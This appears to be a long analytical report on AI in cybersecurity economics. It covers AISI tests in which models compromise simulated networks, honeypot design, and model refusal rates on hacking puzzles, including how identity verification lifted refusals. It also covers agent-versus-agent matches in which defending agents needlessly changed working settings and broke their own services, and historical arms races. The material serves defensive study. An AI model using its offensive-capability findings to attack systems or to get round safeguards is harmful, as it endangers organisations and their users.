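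Britain is introducing passkeys for the more than 23 million users of GOV.UK One Login, the account people use for government services, Whitehouse reported in September. Attackers can still get around passkeys by stealing the file that keeps a browser logged in or persuading a help desk to reset the account.

Network separation limits what an intruder can reach. If a company has 1,000 machines on one network, an intruder on any of them can try to break into the other 999. If the company divides the network into ten parts of 100 machines and blocks traffic between them, the intruder can try only the 99 others in its part. An AI agent will work through those 99 faster than a person would, but more tokens won't get it to the other 900 unless it finds a flaw or gap in the barrier. Real networks usually have some gaps, because the parts need to exchange data.

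A company can also take systems off the internet. Whitehouse wrote in September that the NCSC was continuing to focus on doing this for industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery such as pumps and production lines. These are often hard to patch because patching them means stopping the machinery.

All four measures can also reduce inference costs. If closing unused services halved the company's 10,000 daily alerts, the company would save $5,000 a day on investigations. Work that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in 20 days, even if it never prevented a break-in.

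Ordinary security still isn't cheap. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment. Larger organisations have to pay more, and somebody has to maintain the barriers and check for new gaps. But an organisation's costs depend mainly on what it owns, whereas in a spending contest they would depend on what attackers spend.

### Decoys that waste an attacker's money

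A defender can try to waste attackers' time and tokens as well as keep them out. One way is to set up a honeypot, a fake system with no legitimate users, so anyone who logs in is probably hostile. The defender can learn about the visitor's methods while they explore it.

In *Make the Adversary Spend More*, Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026) built a honeypot that imitates a Linux server. Visitors log in through SSH, the usual way to control a server remotely by typing commands. Most of the system is Cowrie, conventional honeypot software with a fake file system and built-in responses to common commands. If a visitor tries certain hacking tools without having installed them, the system replies that it can't find the command. It also stores and reuses earlier responses. Only the remaining commands go to a language model, which runs on the defender's own machine and makes up a plausible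 reply.

This design used 63 per cent fewer tokens per session than a simple version of the same decoy that relied on the language model throughout, about 4,900 instead of 13,100. It also cut the number of calls to the model from ten to four. Ordinary software again contributed most, as about 70 per cent of the saving came from letting Cowrie answer the commands it already handled. By the paper's rough estimate, the model uses 0.3 watt-hours of electricity per session, enough to run a 10-watt light bulb for about two minutes.

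Making the replies convincing was harder. Some models printed their reasoning, such as "The user wants to", in what was supposed to be the output of a Linux server. Gemma 4 26B passed 97 per cent of automatic plausibility checks when it ran alone, but only 57 per cent inside the honeypot, where Cowrie had already handled the easy commands. After the researchers suppressed the reasoning, Gemma passed about 100 per cent of the checks on a set of 13 commands.

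The full design would also recognise returning intruders and show each one the server as they had left it, including any files or back doors they had added. An ordinary honeypot resets itself, which can reveal that it is a decoy. The model would write its replies from a stored record of each intruder's changes, because models tend to lose such details. The prototype keeps some information between sessions but doesn't yet give each attacker a separate server.

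Whether a decoy deters an attacker depends on what the attacker hopes to gain. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues write the attacker's expected profit as *pqV* − *C*, where *p* is the perceived chance of reaching the data, *q* reflects how genuine and useful the attacker expects the data to be, *V* is the data's value to the attacker, and *C* is the cost of the operation. Decoys can lower *p* and *q* and raise *C*.

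Suppose an attacker's agent spends $5 on a target and has a 1 per cent chance of reaching data worth $2,000. The attempt is worth $20 on average, for a profit of $15. If the attacker expects three quarters of such finds to be decoys, the attempt is worth $5 and the profit disappears. But if the data were worth $1 million, the attempt would still be worth $2,500. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues therefore expect decoys to put off opportunistic attackers. Decoys can only delay determined attackers and provide intelligence about them.

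The experiment didn't measure what the decoy costs attackers, so the 63 per cent is evidence that decoys can be cheap to run, but it doesn't show that they make attackers spend more. The defender's cost also varies somewhat, because every session uses some inference. With a model billed by the token, a flood of visitors would increase the defender's bill. Running the model locally caps the cost, and a flood would slow the decoy down instead.

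### When good practice may not be enough

The attackers in the NCSC's November account used cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access, and the newest models are more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network in every run, even though AISI had secured the network in line with good practice. On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that frontier models' progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

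If good practice can't keep the best models out, even a careful organisation will have to notice intruders and respond in time. The case for AI was strongest in this part of defence. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show whether stopping the attack would take an agent or just conventional monitoring.

Chismon's argument is also a problem for those who prefer ordinary security work. If budgets and approvals hold defenders back, those constraints will delay patching, separating networks and replacing old servers too. Organisations have been told to do these things for years, and attackers can still find forgotten keys. A manager may find it easier to get £13,000 for an AI search than permission to rebuild a network.

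Some ordinary security work may also need AI to be done well. In the government's trial, models traced vulnerabilities from one service to another, which the Government Cyber Coordination Centre says traditional scanners can't do. The NCSC is also building defensive agents through Cyber Shield, so it evidently doesn't think it has to choose between agents and ordinary security work.

Most organisations therefore have to decide what to do first. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones, the gap AISI found in July, attackers could be running something as capable as Astra without safeguards by the middle of 2027. A company that spends the months before then shutting down unused services and introducing passkeys will have fewer alerts to investigate when that happens. If it buys an agent first, it may end up paying to monitor servers it didn't need to keep online.

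## How far extra inference helps attackers and defenders in tests

Security becomes a spending contest only if attackers keep getting further by buying more tokens and defenders can hold them back by doing the same. AISI has tested attacking agents on simulated networks. Other researchers have measured how a bigger budget affects agents that investigate attacks, and pitted attacking agents against defending agents.

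### A network with a planted way in

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

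Mythos Preview was still improving at its limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expects that more would have helped. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the range, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Across them, the gains from extra tokens were logarithmic and showed no sign of levelling off. Weak models can't make much use of a large budget, though. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes a later chart on which GPT-4o and other old models level off early, while the newest ones climb steeply beyond one million tokens.

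The benefit of extra inference also depends on the task. When AISI raised budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on software engineering tasks improved by about 25 per cent. On a set of medical tasks, all the models reached their limit within the standard budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. AISI found that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by testing an exploit, and hardly at all where feedback is missing or late. This supports Epp's point that attackers benefit from quick checks.

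The Last Ones is easier than a real network because AISI put weaknesses in it on purpose, it has no defenders or defensive tools, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore show how far an attacker can get by spending money on inference when nobody is trying to stop the attack.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Ten attempts is a small sample. Two equally good models that each succeed about half the time would differ by at least as much as these two versions did in about a quarter of comparisons. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had completed it before.

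### A network without one

AISI wanted its next test network to stay difficult for some time. It spent five months on Zero Energy, which simulates the office network of a company doing sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin gives the results for the three OpenAI models AISI tested.

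| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Both Astra models cost roughly $10 to $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but an attacker couldn't count on that price, because a typical run on the same network cost $168. That is still less than the roughly $425 that one Mythos attempt on the easier range probably cost in April.

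AISI ran the models with their safeguards off, so the public could not simply have repeated the attack with the released version. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to notice the intruder and respond. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they had no login details but started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. We can therefore learn a lot from the test about moving through a hardened network, but much less about breaking into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

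The range had no internet access, so the models had to build or repair tools they couldn't download. Its network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search.

### Better models against more tokens

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is the most useful result for judging whether tokens will decide the outcome, as Breunig expects, or the model's intelligence will, as Sanfilippo expects. Sol was capable enough to nearly complete The Last Ones in AISI's July tests, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. But it failed every time on Zero Energy, while both of its successors succeeded in every completed run.

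AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so its failure doesn't settle the question in Sanfilippo's favor. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the testing company Irregular, AISI warns that small budgets can hide what recent models can do. Sol's chance of success may therefore be zero or just small. The difference hardly mattered to an attacker choosing what to buy in November 2026, because the better model got in for $168.

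*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, published by MIRI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 times as much inference to reach the same score. The estimate isn't specific to security. MIRI also finds that smaller models need even more extra inference to keep up on hard, long tasks, because larger models gain more from each token.

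AISI's tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, fit this pattern. On 70 short security tasks with equal token limits, AISI found it about as good as the best closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it was about seven months behind. An attacker with a cheap model may therefore be closer to the leaders at finding a single flaw than at completing a long attack. The test can't show whether a model that fails a long attack lacks hacking skill or loses track of its plan.

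Models have also improved quickly on a fixed token budget. AISI estimates the length of security task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time with 2.5 million tokens. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend. An attacker can therefore get further each year with the same number of tokens, and in principle so can a defender who uses the same models.

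### Puzzles and investigations on the same budget

AISI's ranges have no defender, so they can't show whether defenders get as much for their money as attackers do. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave the same models offensive and defensive tasks and recorded the cost of each attempt.

The offensive test was Cybench, a set of 39 puzzles from hacking competitions. In each, the agent had to break into a small system or decode something to recover a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The defensive test used Boss of the SOC, a public exercise from 2017 with records of two attacks on an imaginary company, one on its website and one with ransomware. Agents searched the records to answer 31 questions worth 10,300 points in total. After a wrong answer, the agent got a hint, which reduced the points it could earn for a later correct answer. Each model made three attempts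 at every puzzle and question, usually with a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt.

More money clearly helped DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, solve the puzzles. Kassianik and colleagues took its finished attempts, which had a limit of $2.10 each, and worked out which would have succeeded with a limit of $0.80. The success rate was 76.1 per cent at the lower limit and 86.4 per cent at the higher one, a difference of 12 successes in 117 attempts. Those extra successes cost about $1.54 each, compared with 34 cents each for the first 89.

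In the investigations, doubling DeepSeek's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 per cent. The margin of error ranges from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 6.9, so a useful improvement is still possible. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that defensive work depends more on choosing the right searches than on a large budget.

The bills suggest a slightly different reading. DeepSeek spent $43.50 on all its investigations with the lower limit and $39.29 with the higher one. The average attempt cost less than 50 cents either way, so most never came near the limit. Doubling the limit therefore didn't test what happens when an agent spends twice as much. DeepSeek mostly stopped of its own accord, often with a wrong answer. (A separate limit on the number of messages also stopped 14 of the 93 attempts in the $4.20 run.)

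The reason is probably feedback. An agent can usually recognise a flag when it finds one, so it can keep going until it does. An agent looking for the address an intruder came from may find a plausible but wrong one and have no way to detect the error. A defender who wants to use more inference would have to use it differently, for instance by having a second agent check the answer.

Buying a better model helped more on the investigations. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9 per cent, 21 points more than DeepSeek, and cost a third less, at $28.80 in total. It made 603 searches and other tool calls, against DeepSeek's 4,450. But on the puzzles, DeepSeek made up for its weaknesses by trying more things. It was still solving some after 800 tool calls and finished ahead of Opus.

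### Does defence really gain less from a bigger budget?

DeepSeek shows the clearest difference between attack and defence, but not all the other models follow the same pattern. The next table shows how many percentage points each model gained when Kassianik and colleagues raised the limit from $0.80 to the full amount. The figures in brackets are the gain as a share of the percentage points the model still lacked at $0.80.

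| Model | Gain on puzzles | Gain on investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 (42%) | 2.6 (30%) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 10.3 (43%) | 0.0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 (31%) | 6.9 (27%) |

GPT-5.5 gained more on the investigations than on the puzzles. It had already solved 91.5 per cent of the puzzles for $0.80 or less, so there was little left to gain. Opus also had little left to gain on the investigations, where it had 91.3 per cent of the points at $0.80. For each of these two models, the bigger budget removed a fairly similar share of the remaining failures on the puzzles and the investigations. Only DeepSeek showed a sharp contrast between the two.

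The experiment modestly supports the idea that attackers gain more than defenders from extra inference. It more strongly supports the idea that a defender should choose a good model before paying for a long run of a cheap one.

### Refusals and remembered answers

Safeguards affected the puzzle results more than spending did. The costs per solve in this table are the figures Kassianik and colleagues published for the $2.10 limit.

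| Model | Puzzles solved | Puzzle attempts refused | Cost per solve | Investigation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | $1.16 | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 of 117 | $1.45 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 of 117 | $1.31 | 83.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | $3.18 | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 of 117 | $1.43 | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | $0.42 | 91.4% |
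| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 117 of 117 | – | 88.4% |

The published costs are probably about three times too high as a price for one successful attempt, because they seem to be the total bill for all three rounds divided by the number of puzzles solved in an average round. The bill for DeepSeek v4 Pro, a larger relative of Flash, suggests this. It was $64.58, which would be about $1.70 per attempt if it covered a single round, but the limit per attempt was $0.75. With the correction, GPT-5.5 would have cost about 39 cents per success, and the ranking of the models stays the same.

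Fable scored zero because its safeguards led it to refuse every puzzle before using any tools. Sol succeeded in all 11 attempts it didn't refuse. After the researchers' account passed the first level of OpenAI's identity checks, Sol's success rate rose to 87.2 per cent. Verification may not be the only cause, because OpenAI may have changed the service between the earlier and later runs. Luna's score on the puzzles fell over the same period, and all three GPT-5.6 models did worse on the investigations.

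Refusals were much rarer in the defensive test. Fable refused at some point in 5 of 93 attempts, Opus in 2, and the GPT-5.6 models in none, so an agent that reads logs is unlikely to trigger safeguards often. A defender who wants to attack its own network may have to pass identity checks or use a model like DeepSeek, which refused nothing. Refusals to help with attacks lose the provider a sale. They would have denied an unverified attacker the strongest models, but that attacker could still have used DeepSeek, which solves 86 per cent of the puzzles.

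Another weakness of the investigation scores is that Boss of the SOC has been public since 2017, so its questions and answers may have appeared in the models' training data. Kassianik and colleagues checked this by asking six models the questions without letting them search the records or use any other tool. Opus still got 50.0 per cent of the points, Sol 50.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 54.9 per cent. When the prompt also contained the answers to earlier questions in the exercise, Opus rose to 74.8 per cent and Sol to 77.2 per cent.

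A bigger budget can look useless when a model already remembers the answers. This may partly explain why Opus gained so little in the investigations. Terra's score is easier to trust. It got 18.4 per cent from the questions alone and 92.1 per cent with the tools, so most of its points must have come from what it did during the test. Kassianik and colleagues want future tests to use private or recent incidents, and they don't treat their results as proof that agents are ready for a working SOC.

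The exercise was also easier than an analyst's job. Agents knew that an attack had happened and received a specific question about it. For 23 of the 31 questions, they also received facts that an investigator would have to establish first. A real SOC has to pick out the attack from thousands of alerts before anyone can ask such questions. The recorded costs also leave out the search system and the time of the people who check the agent's work.

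### Attackers and defenders on the same machines

Unlike the tests so far, an early experiment in *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) let each side respond to the other. It consisted of 23 matches of 15 minutes each on Hack The Box, a hacking practice site. Two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack its opponent's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025.

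Attacking agents got into the other machine in 13 of 46 cases (28.3 per cent), while defending agents patched at least one flaw in 25 (54.3 per cent), a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. But a patch isn't much use if it breaks the service it was meant to protect. Defenders patched a flaw and kept everything running in 23.9 per cent of cases, and in 15.2 per cent they did so without any intruder getting in during the match. Neither figure differs reliably from the attackers' 28.3 per cent.

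The scores show how much the defenders harmed themselves. Twelve matches were draws and 11 had a winner. Only three of the wins involved a captured flag, and the other eight went to the team whose services had stayed up longer. Defending agents often changed settings that were already fine, such as those for remote login. These matches fit Chismon's warning that a defender's mistake can look just like an attack.

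Balassone and colleagues read the results as evidence against the view that AI naturally favours attackers. That reading is reasonable, but 46 cases are too few to establish that the two sides are equal. When uptime counts, the margin of error runs from a 22-point lead for attackers to a 14-point lead for defenders. The defenders also had full control of their machines from the start, while the attackers had only an address. Fifteen minutes is too short for most long attacks, and people sometimes had to step in when the agents got stuck. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software they tested and recommend.

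Newer results suggest that models haven't improved equally at everything an intruder has to do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on short tasks. The success rate for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85 per cent with Sol to 100 per cent with Astra, and the rate for simulated network attacks rose from 94 to 100 per cent. The rate for avoiding detection barely changed, from 51 to 52 per cent. If this holds outside the laboratory, an agent that can get through almost any network may still be fairly easy to notice, as the attacks of autumn 2026 were.

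Irregular also found that Astra couldn't break into fully hardened targets, although it solved Zero Energy in all 11 of its completed runs. The extra access on Zero Energy may explain part of the difference, and Irregular and AISI may define "hardened" differently. The Zero Energy result is weak evidence that Astra could get through every well-built defence from outside.

### The missing experiment

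None of these tests had attackers and defenders compete while varying how much each side spent. AISI's tests had no defenders, Kassianik and colleagues tested attack and defence separately, and Balassone and colleagues gave both teams the same model and the same 15 minutes. The missing experiment would give each side a budget of $10, $100 or $1,000, in all nine combinations, on live systems that people rely on, and would measure break-ins, outages and the money each side actually spent.

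If Breunig is right, how often attackers get in should depend mostly on the ratio of the two budgets, so $100 against $100 would turn out much like $1,000 against $1,000. If Sanfilippo is right, bigger budgets should eventually stop changing the results, though switching to a better model would still change them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests that raising both budgets together would help attackers at first and defenders later, at least if defenders manage to fix what they find. Repeating the matches after closing unused services and separating parts of the network would show whether this ordinary security work reduces break-ins more than a tenfold increase in the defender's budget does.

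Such an experiment would need many more matches than anyone has run on Zero Energy. Distinguishing a 30 per cent break-in rate from a 20 per cent rate takes about 290 matches per combination, or 2,610 in all. At $168 per attack, the attackers' inference would cost about $440,000, and the defenders' inference would add to that. OpenAI spent $1.2 million on its Linux exploit test, so a large lab or a government could afford this experiment.

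The experiment is harder to run on live systems, because no hospital would let researchers attack its patient records thousands of times to see how often they went down. A copy with simulated staff and patients would be safer, but it would miss some of the confusion that real users cause, which accounts for much of the difficulty of defence. In April AISI said that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response to incidents. It could run most of the experiment on those ranges if it gave the defenders agents and varied their budgets.

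## What earlier security arms races show

No experiment has yet shown how far AI attackers and defenders would drive up each other's spending. But attackers have automated before, with spam, self-changing viruses, bulk-created accounts and floods of junk traffic, and each time defenders had to automate in response. These earlier races show who ended up paying and whether spending kept growing.

### Spam and the large mail hosts

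*“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) uses market research to estimate that spammers sent about 47 billion emails a day in mid-2004. The average user received about 80 spam emails and 45 legitimate ones each day. Paying people to sort that much mail would have cost too much, so software had to do it.

Many spam filters learned from examples of spam and legitimate mail. Suppose a word appears in 20 per cent of spam but only 0.1 per cent of legitimate mail. When 65 per cent of all email is spam, the odds that a new message is spam start at about 1.9 to 1. If the message contains the word, the filter multiplies those odds by 200, to about 370 to 1. It does the same for other words, and it learns new ones when users mark messages as spam. When spammers misspelled words or added harmless text, the filters learned from those changes too.

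Laurie and Clayton report that the best commercial filters of the time let through about six spam messages for every 100 legitimate ones. At that rate, the average user would receive about three spam messages a day instead of 80.

Large mail hosts had an advantage because they could pool what they learned. If a spammer writes to a million people, a host with 300,000 of them can learn from the first few complaints and protect the rest. A company with 50 mailboxes may see the message only once. (In Bono's model, a defender that links its signals has a similar advantage.) Reiley and Rao wrote in a 2012 working paper on the economics of spam that these economies of scale helped concentrate email among a few providers. Spam was a cost to those providers but also gave people a reason to move their mail there.

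*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. The cost was about 100 times the revenue, and the ratio would be higher if it included costs in other countries. Losses would also have been much larger without private spending on filters.

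This counts against Breunig's idea that the value of an exploit determines how much the defender has to spend. A spammer could impose a small cost on hundreds of millions of people to make a few sales, and those costs added up to far more than the sales were worth. An AI agent that tries thousands of networks could do the same, because even the organisations it fails to break into have to investigate the alerts.

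Spam made up 80 to 90 per cent of email traffic for several years and showed signs of a decline only in 2012, according to Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013). Spammers didn't give up, but most users stopped noticing the race long before 2012 because their mail host ran the filter and covered the cost from advertising or subscriptions.

### Why making senders pay didn't work

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making a sender's computer solve a puzzle for every email, an approach now called proof of work. Someone who sent 20 emails a day would hardly notice, but a spammer who sent millions would run out of computing time. In hashcash, the best-known version, the puzzle is a hash search like Bitcoin's, tied to the date and the recipient's address so that a spammer can't reuse an answer for other recipients. The recipient can check the answer almost instantly.

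Laurie and Clayton worked out how hard the puzzle would have to be to deter spammers. They put the cost of running a computer for spam at about $1 a day, and assumed that a spammer with 100 machines would want $1 a day in profit from each. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per email, each machine would have to send 40,000 emails a day to cover both. A puzzle that took 2.2 seconds would limit it to that number, and a slightly harder one would make the business unattractive.

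But if puzzles made spam scarcer, spammers could charge more. They had once charged 0.1 cents per email, and Laurie and Clayton thought advertisers could afford that again. About three spam messages in 100,000 led to a sale, so each sale would cost the advertiser about $33, less than the $50 a mortgage lead was worth. At that price, a machine had to send only 2,000 emails a day to earn its $2.

They then considered spammers who used other people's computers. Viruses had already infected huge numbers of machines, and a spammer who controlled those machines would not pay for the hardware or electricity.

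| The spammer | Emails per machine per day | Puzzle time per email |
|---|---|---|
| Buys machines and charges 0.005 cents per email | 40,000 | 2.2 seconds |
| Buys machines and charges 0.1 cents per email | 2,000 | 43 seconds |
| Controls a million stolen machines | 250 | 346 seconds |

The last row shows the limit needed to keep spam to one message for every 100 legitimate ones. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, so a limit of 250 was only about four times average use, and many people send their mail in bursts. Using records from a British internet provider with about 50,000 active senders, Laurie and Clayton estimated that the puzzles would inconvenience 5 per cent of legitimate users under a 2,000-email limit and 13 per cent under a 250-email one.

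The scheme already struggled against spammers who paid for their own machines, and stolen machines meant that harder puzzles would mostly burden honest senders. Supporters of proof of work proposed requiring puzzles more selectively. In reply to one objection, Laurie (2004) wrote in *3. Proof-of-work analysis* that requiring them only for a first contact might change the figures but would bring many complications. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, suggested setting puzzles only for messages that a filter already suspected. That would spare most legitimate senders, but it would make the scheme depend on the filter it was meant to improve on.

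Email never adopted puzzles as a general requirement. In *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, Levine (2018) calls the idea clever but too easy to get around, and recalls that Dwork agreed. Clayton, replying in the same discussion, remembers Dwork being positive about it in 2004.

Some of the autumn 2026 attackers used illegally resold access to AI models, which creates a similar problem for Breunig's argument. If stolen access costs a tenth of the list price, an attacker with $100,000 can use as much inference as a defender gets for $1 million. A defender then can't tell just from the value of what it protects how thoroughly an attacker will search.

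Model access is harder to steal unnoticed than computing time was in 2004. Laurie and Clayton pointed out that a virus could solve puzzles in the background without anyone noticing. But heavy use of a stolen model account shows up on someone's bill, and the provider can close the account. Attackers can't easily avoid this by running open-weight models on infected home computers, because most lack the memory for the larger models.

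### Antivirus, from subscription to built-in feature

Antivirus companies at first had a much easier job than mail filters. A researcher would study a new virus and pick out a signature, a sequence of bytes that appeared in every copy. The company then sent the signature to all its customers, whose computers searched their files for it. Viruses and worms copied themselves automatically, so people couldn't have checked each machine by hand, but a signature found by one researcher could protect millions of machines.

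Malware writers responded with programs that changed themselves. A virus can encrypt most of its code with a new key each time it spreads, so two copies do the same damage but have few bytes in common. Withers reports that up to 94 per cent of the malicious programs discovered by 2018 could change their code in some way. (The figure may overstate how many different families of malware did this, because each altered copy can count as another program.)

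Defenders added rules to detect suspicious features or behaviour, such as a program trying to alter other programs. Later they added machine-learning models trained on large collections of harmless and malicious files. Withers considers such models indispensable today. Malware writers could test new versions against antivirus products before releasing them, so antivirus companies had to keep updating their tools.

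That gave antivirus companies a reason to sell subscriptions instead of one-time purchases. For years, home users paid annually for new signatures. But sending a signature to one more customer costs almost nothing, and several companies began giving away basic versions to attract buyers for their paid ones. Microsoft released a free antivirus program for home users in 2009 and built protection into Windows 8 in 2012. Windows users no longer needed a subscription for basic protection, although many businesses still pay for products that monitor all their machines and help staff investigate intrusions.

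The race between malware and antivirus software continued after much of the consumer antivirus market had gone. Microsoft could pay for the protection out of its other income, and safer computers made Windows more attractive. The market for defensive AI could shrink too if makers of operating systems or cloud services included it in what they already sell. The obstacle is the cost of inference, which antivirus companies never had to pay because their scans ran on the customer's processor.

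### CAPTCHAs and the price of a bypass

People used software to open free email accounts and post advertisements on online forums by the thousand. Websites responded with CAPTCHAs, tests meant to be easy for people and hard for computers. In the most common kind, the user typed distorted letters.

*Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) argues that websites largely won the technical race against software. Recognising something new is usually much harder than making it. In the spam and antivirus races the defender has that harder task, but with CAPTCHAs the attacker does, because the website makes the new puzzle and the attacker has to recognise the letters.

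In tests, a program written to beat reCAPTCHA, a widely used service, solved 30 per cent of an older set of puzzles and 18 per cent of a newer one, while people solved 75 to 90 per cent. Reports of the program appeared in mid-December 2009. By late January reCAPTCHA was using a new design, and the program's author never updated the program to solve it.

Attackers got around CAPTCHAs by paying people to solve them. In 2006, workers were bidding to do this for about $10 per thousand. By 2010, services that passed the puzzles to workers in low-wage countries charged as little as $1 per thousand, and the labour alone could cost 50 cents. At that rate, a solver that cost $10,000 to write and was right 30 per cent of the time would have to solve 20 million puzzles before it became cheaper than the workers, which would take more than 65 million attempts. Websites usually changed their puzzles long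 before that. The owner of one solving service, who had tried using software, told Motoyama and colleagues that it was "a big waste of time."

A CAPTCHA therefore didn't keep out an attacker who was willing to pay a tenth of a cent. It made attacks unprofitable only if a new account or forum post was worth less than that. In *CAPTCHA*, Anderson (2010) quotes the researchers' conclusion that the puzzles are an economic obstacle rather than a technical one. They still considered the puzzles useful because, according to a passage quoted in *Economics of CAPTCHA* (2010), a cheap first test reduces how often a website has to use checks that are more expensive and annoy users more. An attacker who wants 100,000 accounts has to pay $100, and more if the website also limits how many accounts can come from one address.

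The burden of CAPTCHAs fell mainly on websites and on users, who spent time on the puzzles and sometimes gave up. The solving services made money, but their workers earned very little. The journalist Brian Krebs predicted in 2012, on his site Krebs on Security, that CAPTCHAs would stay ineffective for as long as people were willing to solve them for pennies. About nine years later, one of these services was still in business when an investigator at F5 went to work for it.

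This race is the best precedent for treating security as a matter of price, but it also shows that a price for each attempt doesn't have to lead to a spending contest. Websites could change the puzzle cheaply or add another kind of check, so they didn't try to outspend the solvers.

### Denial of service and the large networks

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, thousands of machines send a website so much traffic that real visitors can't get through. The attacker often uses a botnet, a collection of hacked devices under one person's control. The Stack reports that in October 2025, Microsoft's cloud service Azure received 15.72 terabits of traffic per second from some 500,000 internet addresses, many belonging to hacked home routers and cameras. No person could sort that traffic by hand, and it would fill an ordinary website's connection before software on the site's server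 could help.

Surviving such an attack takes spare capacity, which is much cheaper to share. Suppose 1,000 websites each need two terabits per second to withstand a large attack. Separately, they would need a total of 2,000 terabits per second. If attackers rarely hit more than ten of them at once, a single network could protect them all with 20. The operator of a large network can also use what it learns from an attack on one customer to protect the others.

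Protection has therefore become concentrated. Cloudflare says on its threat research page (2026) that its network protects more than 20 per cent of the web. The company also gives more than 800 other networks a free list of addresses used in attacks, so that those networks can shut the addresses down.

At first, website owners' bills usually grew with the attacks against them, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said in Slashdot's *DDoS Attacks Will Now Be 'Something You Only Read About In The History Books'* (2017). In 2016, the network company Akamai withdrew its free protection from the site Krebs on Security after a costly attack, and Paine (2016), in *Krebs on Security booted off Akamai network after DDoS attack proves pricey*, offered Cloudflare's help instead. In 2017, Cloudflare promised all its customers, including those who paid nothing, protection against attacks of any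 size at no extra charge.

Cloudflare's *DDoS Threat Report H1 2026* counted 935 attacks of more than one terabit per second in six months. Its *DDoS Threat Report 2026 Q3* reported over 8,200 attacks an hour, up from an average of about 5,400 in 2025. Some of the increase may come from Cloudflare having more customers to watch. But a protected website no longer has to pay more each time the number of attacks rises, because the network protecting it bears that risk and spreads the cost over its paying customers.

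### Protecting the people who sell attacks

Cloudflare's free protection was also available to people who sold attacks, including the operators of "booters", websites where anyone can pay to have another site knocked offline. Krebs on Security (2014) argued that the booter business would probably destroy itself without Cloudflare, and that a company selling protection had a credibility problem if it also protected people who sold attacks.

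Krebs on Security (2015) reported that booter owners liked to attack one another and that few could have afforded commercial protection. One list included more than 200 booters that used Cloudflare for protection. Krebs also described a programmer who worked for two booters and for a company that sold protection from such attacks. The programmer partly admitted the conflict of interest when Krebs asked about it, but said someone else would sell the attacks anyway.

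Cloudflare protected only the websites where customers chose a target and paid. The attack traffic came from elsewhere, as Krebs acknowledged. His claim that most booters would have gone out of business without that protection is plausible, but nobody tested it.

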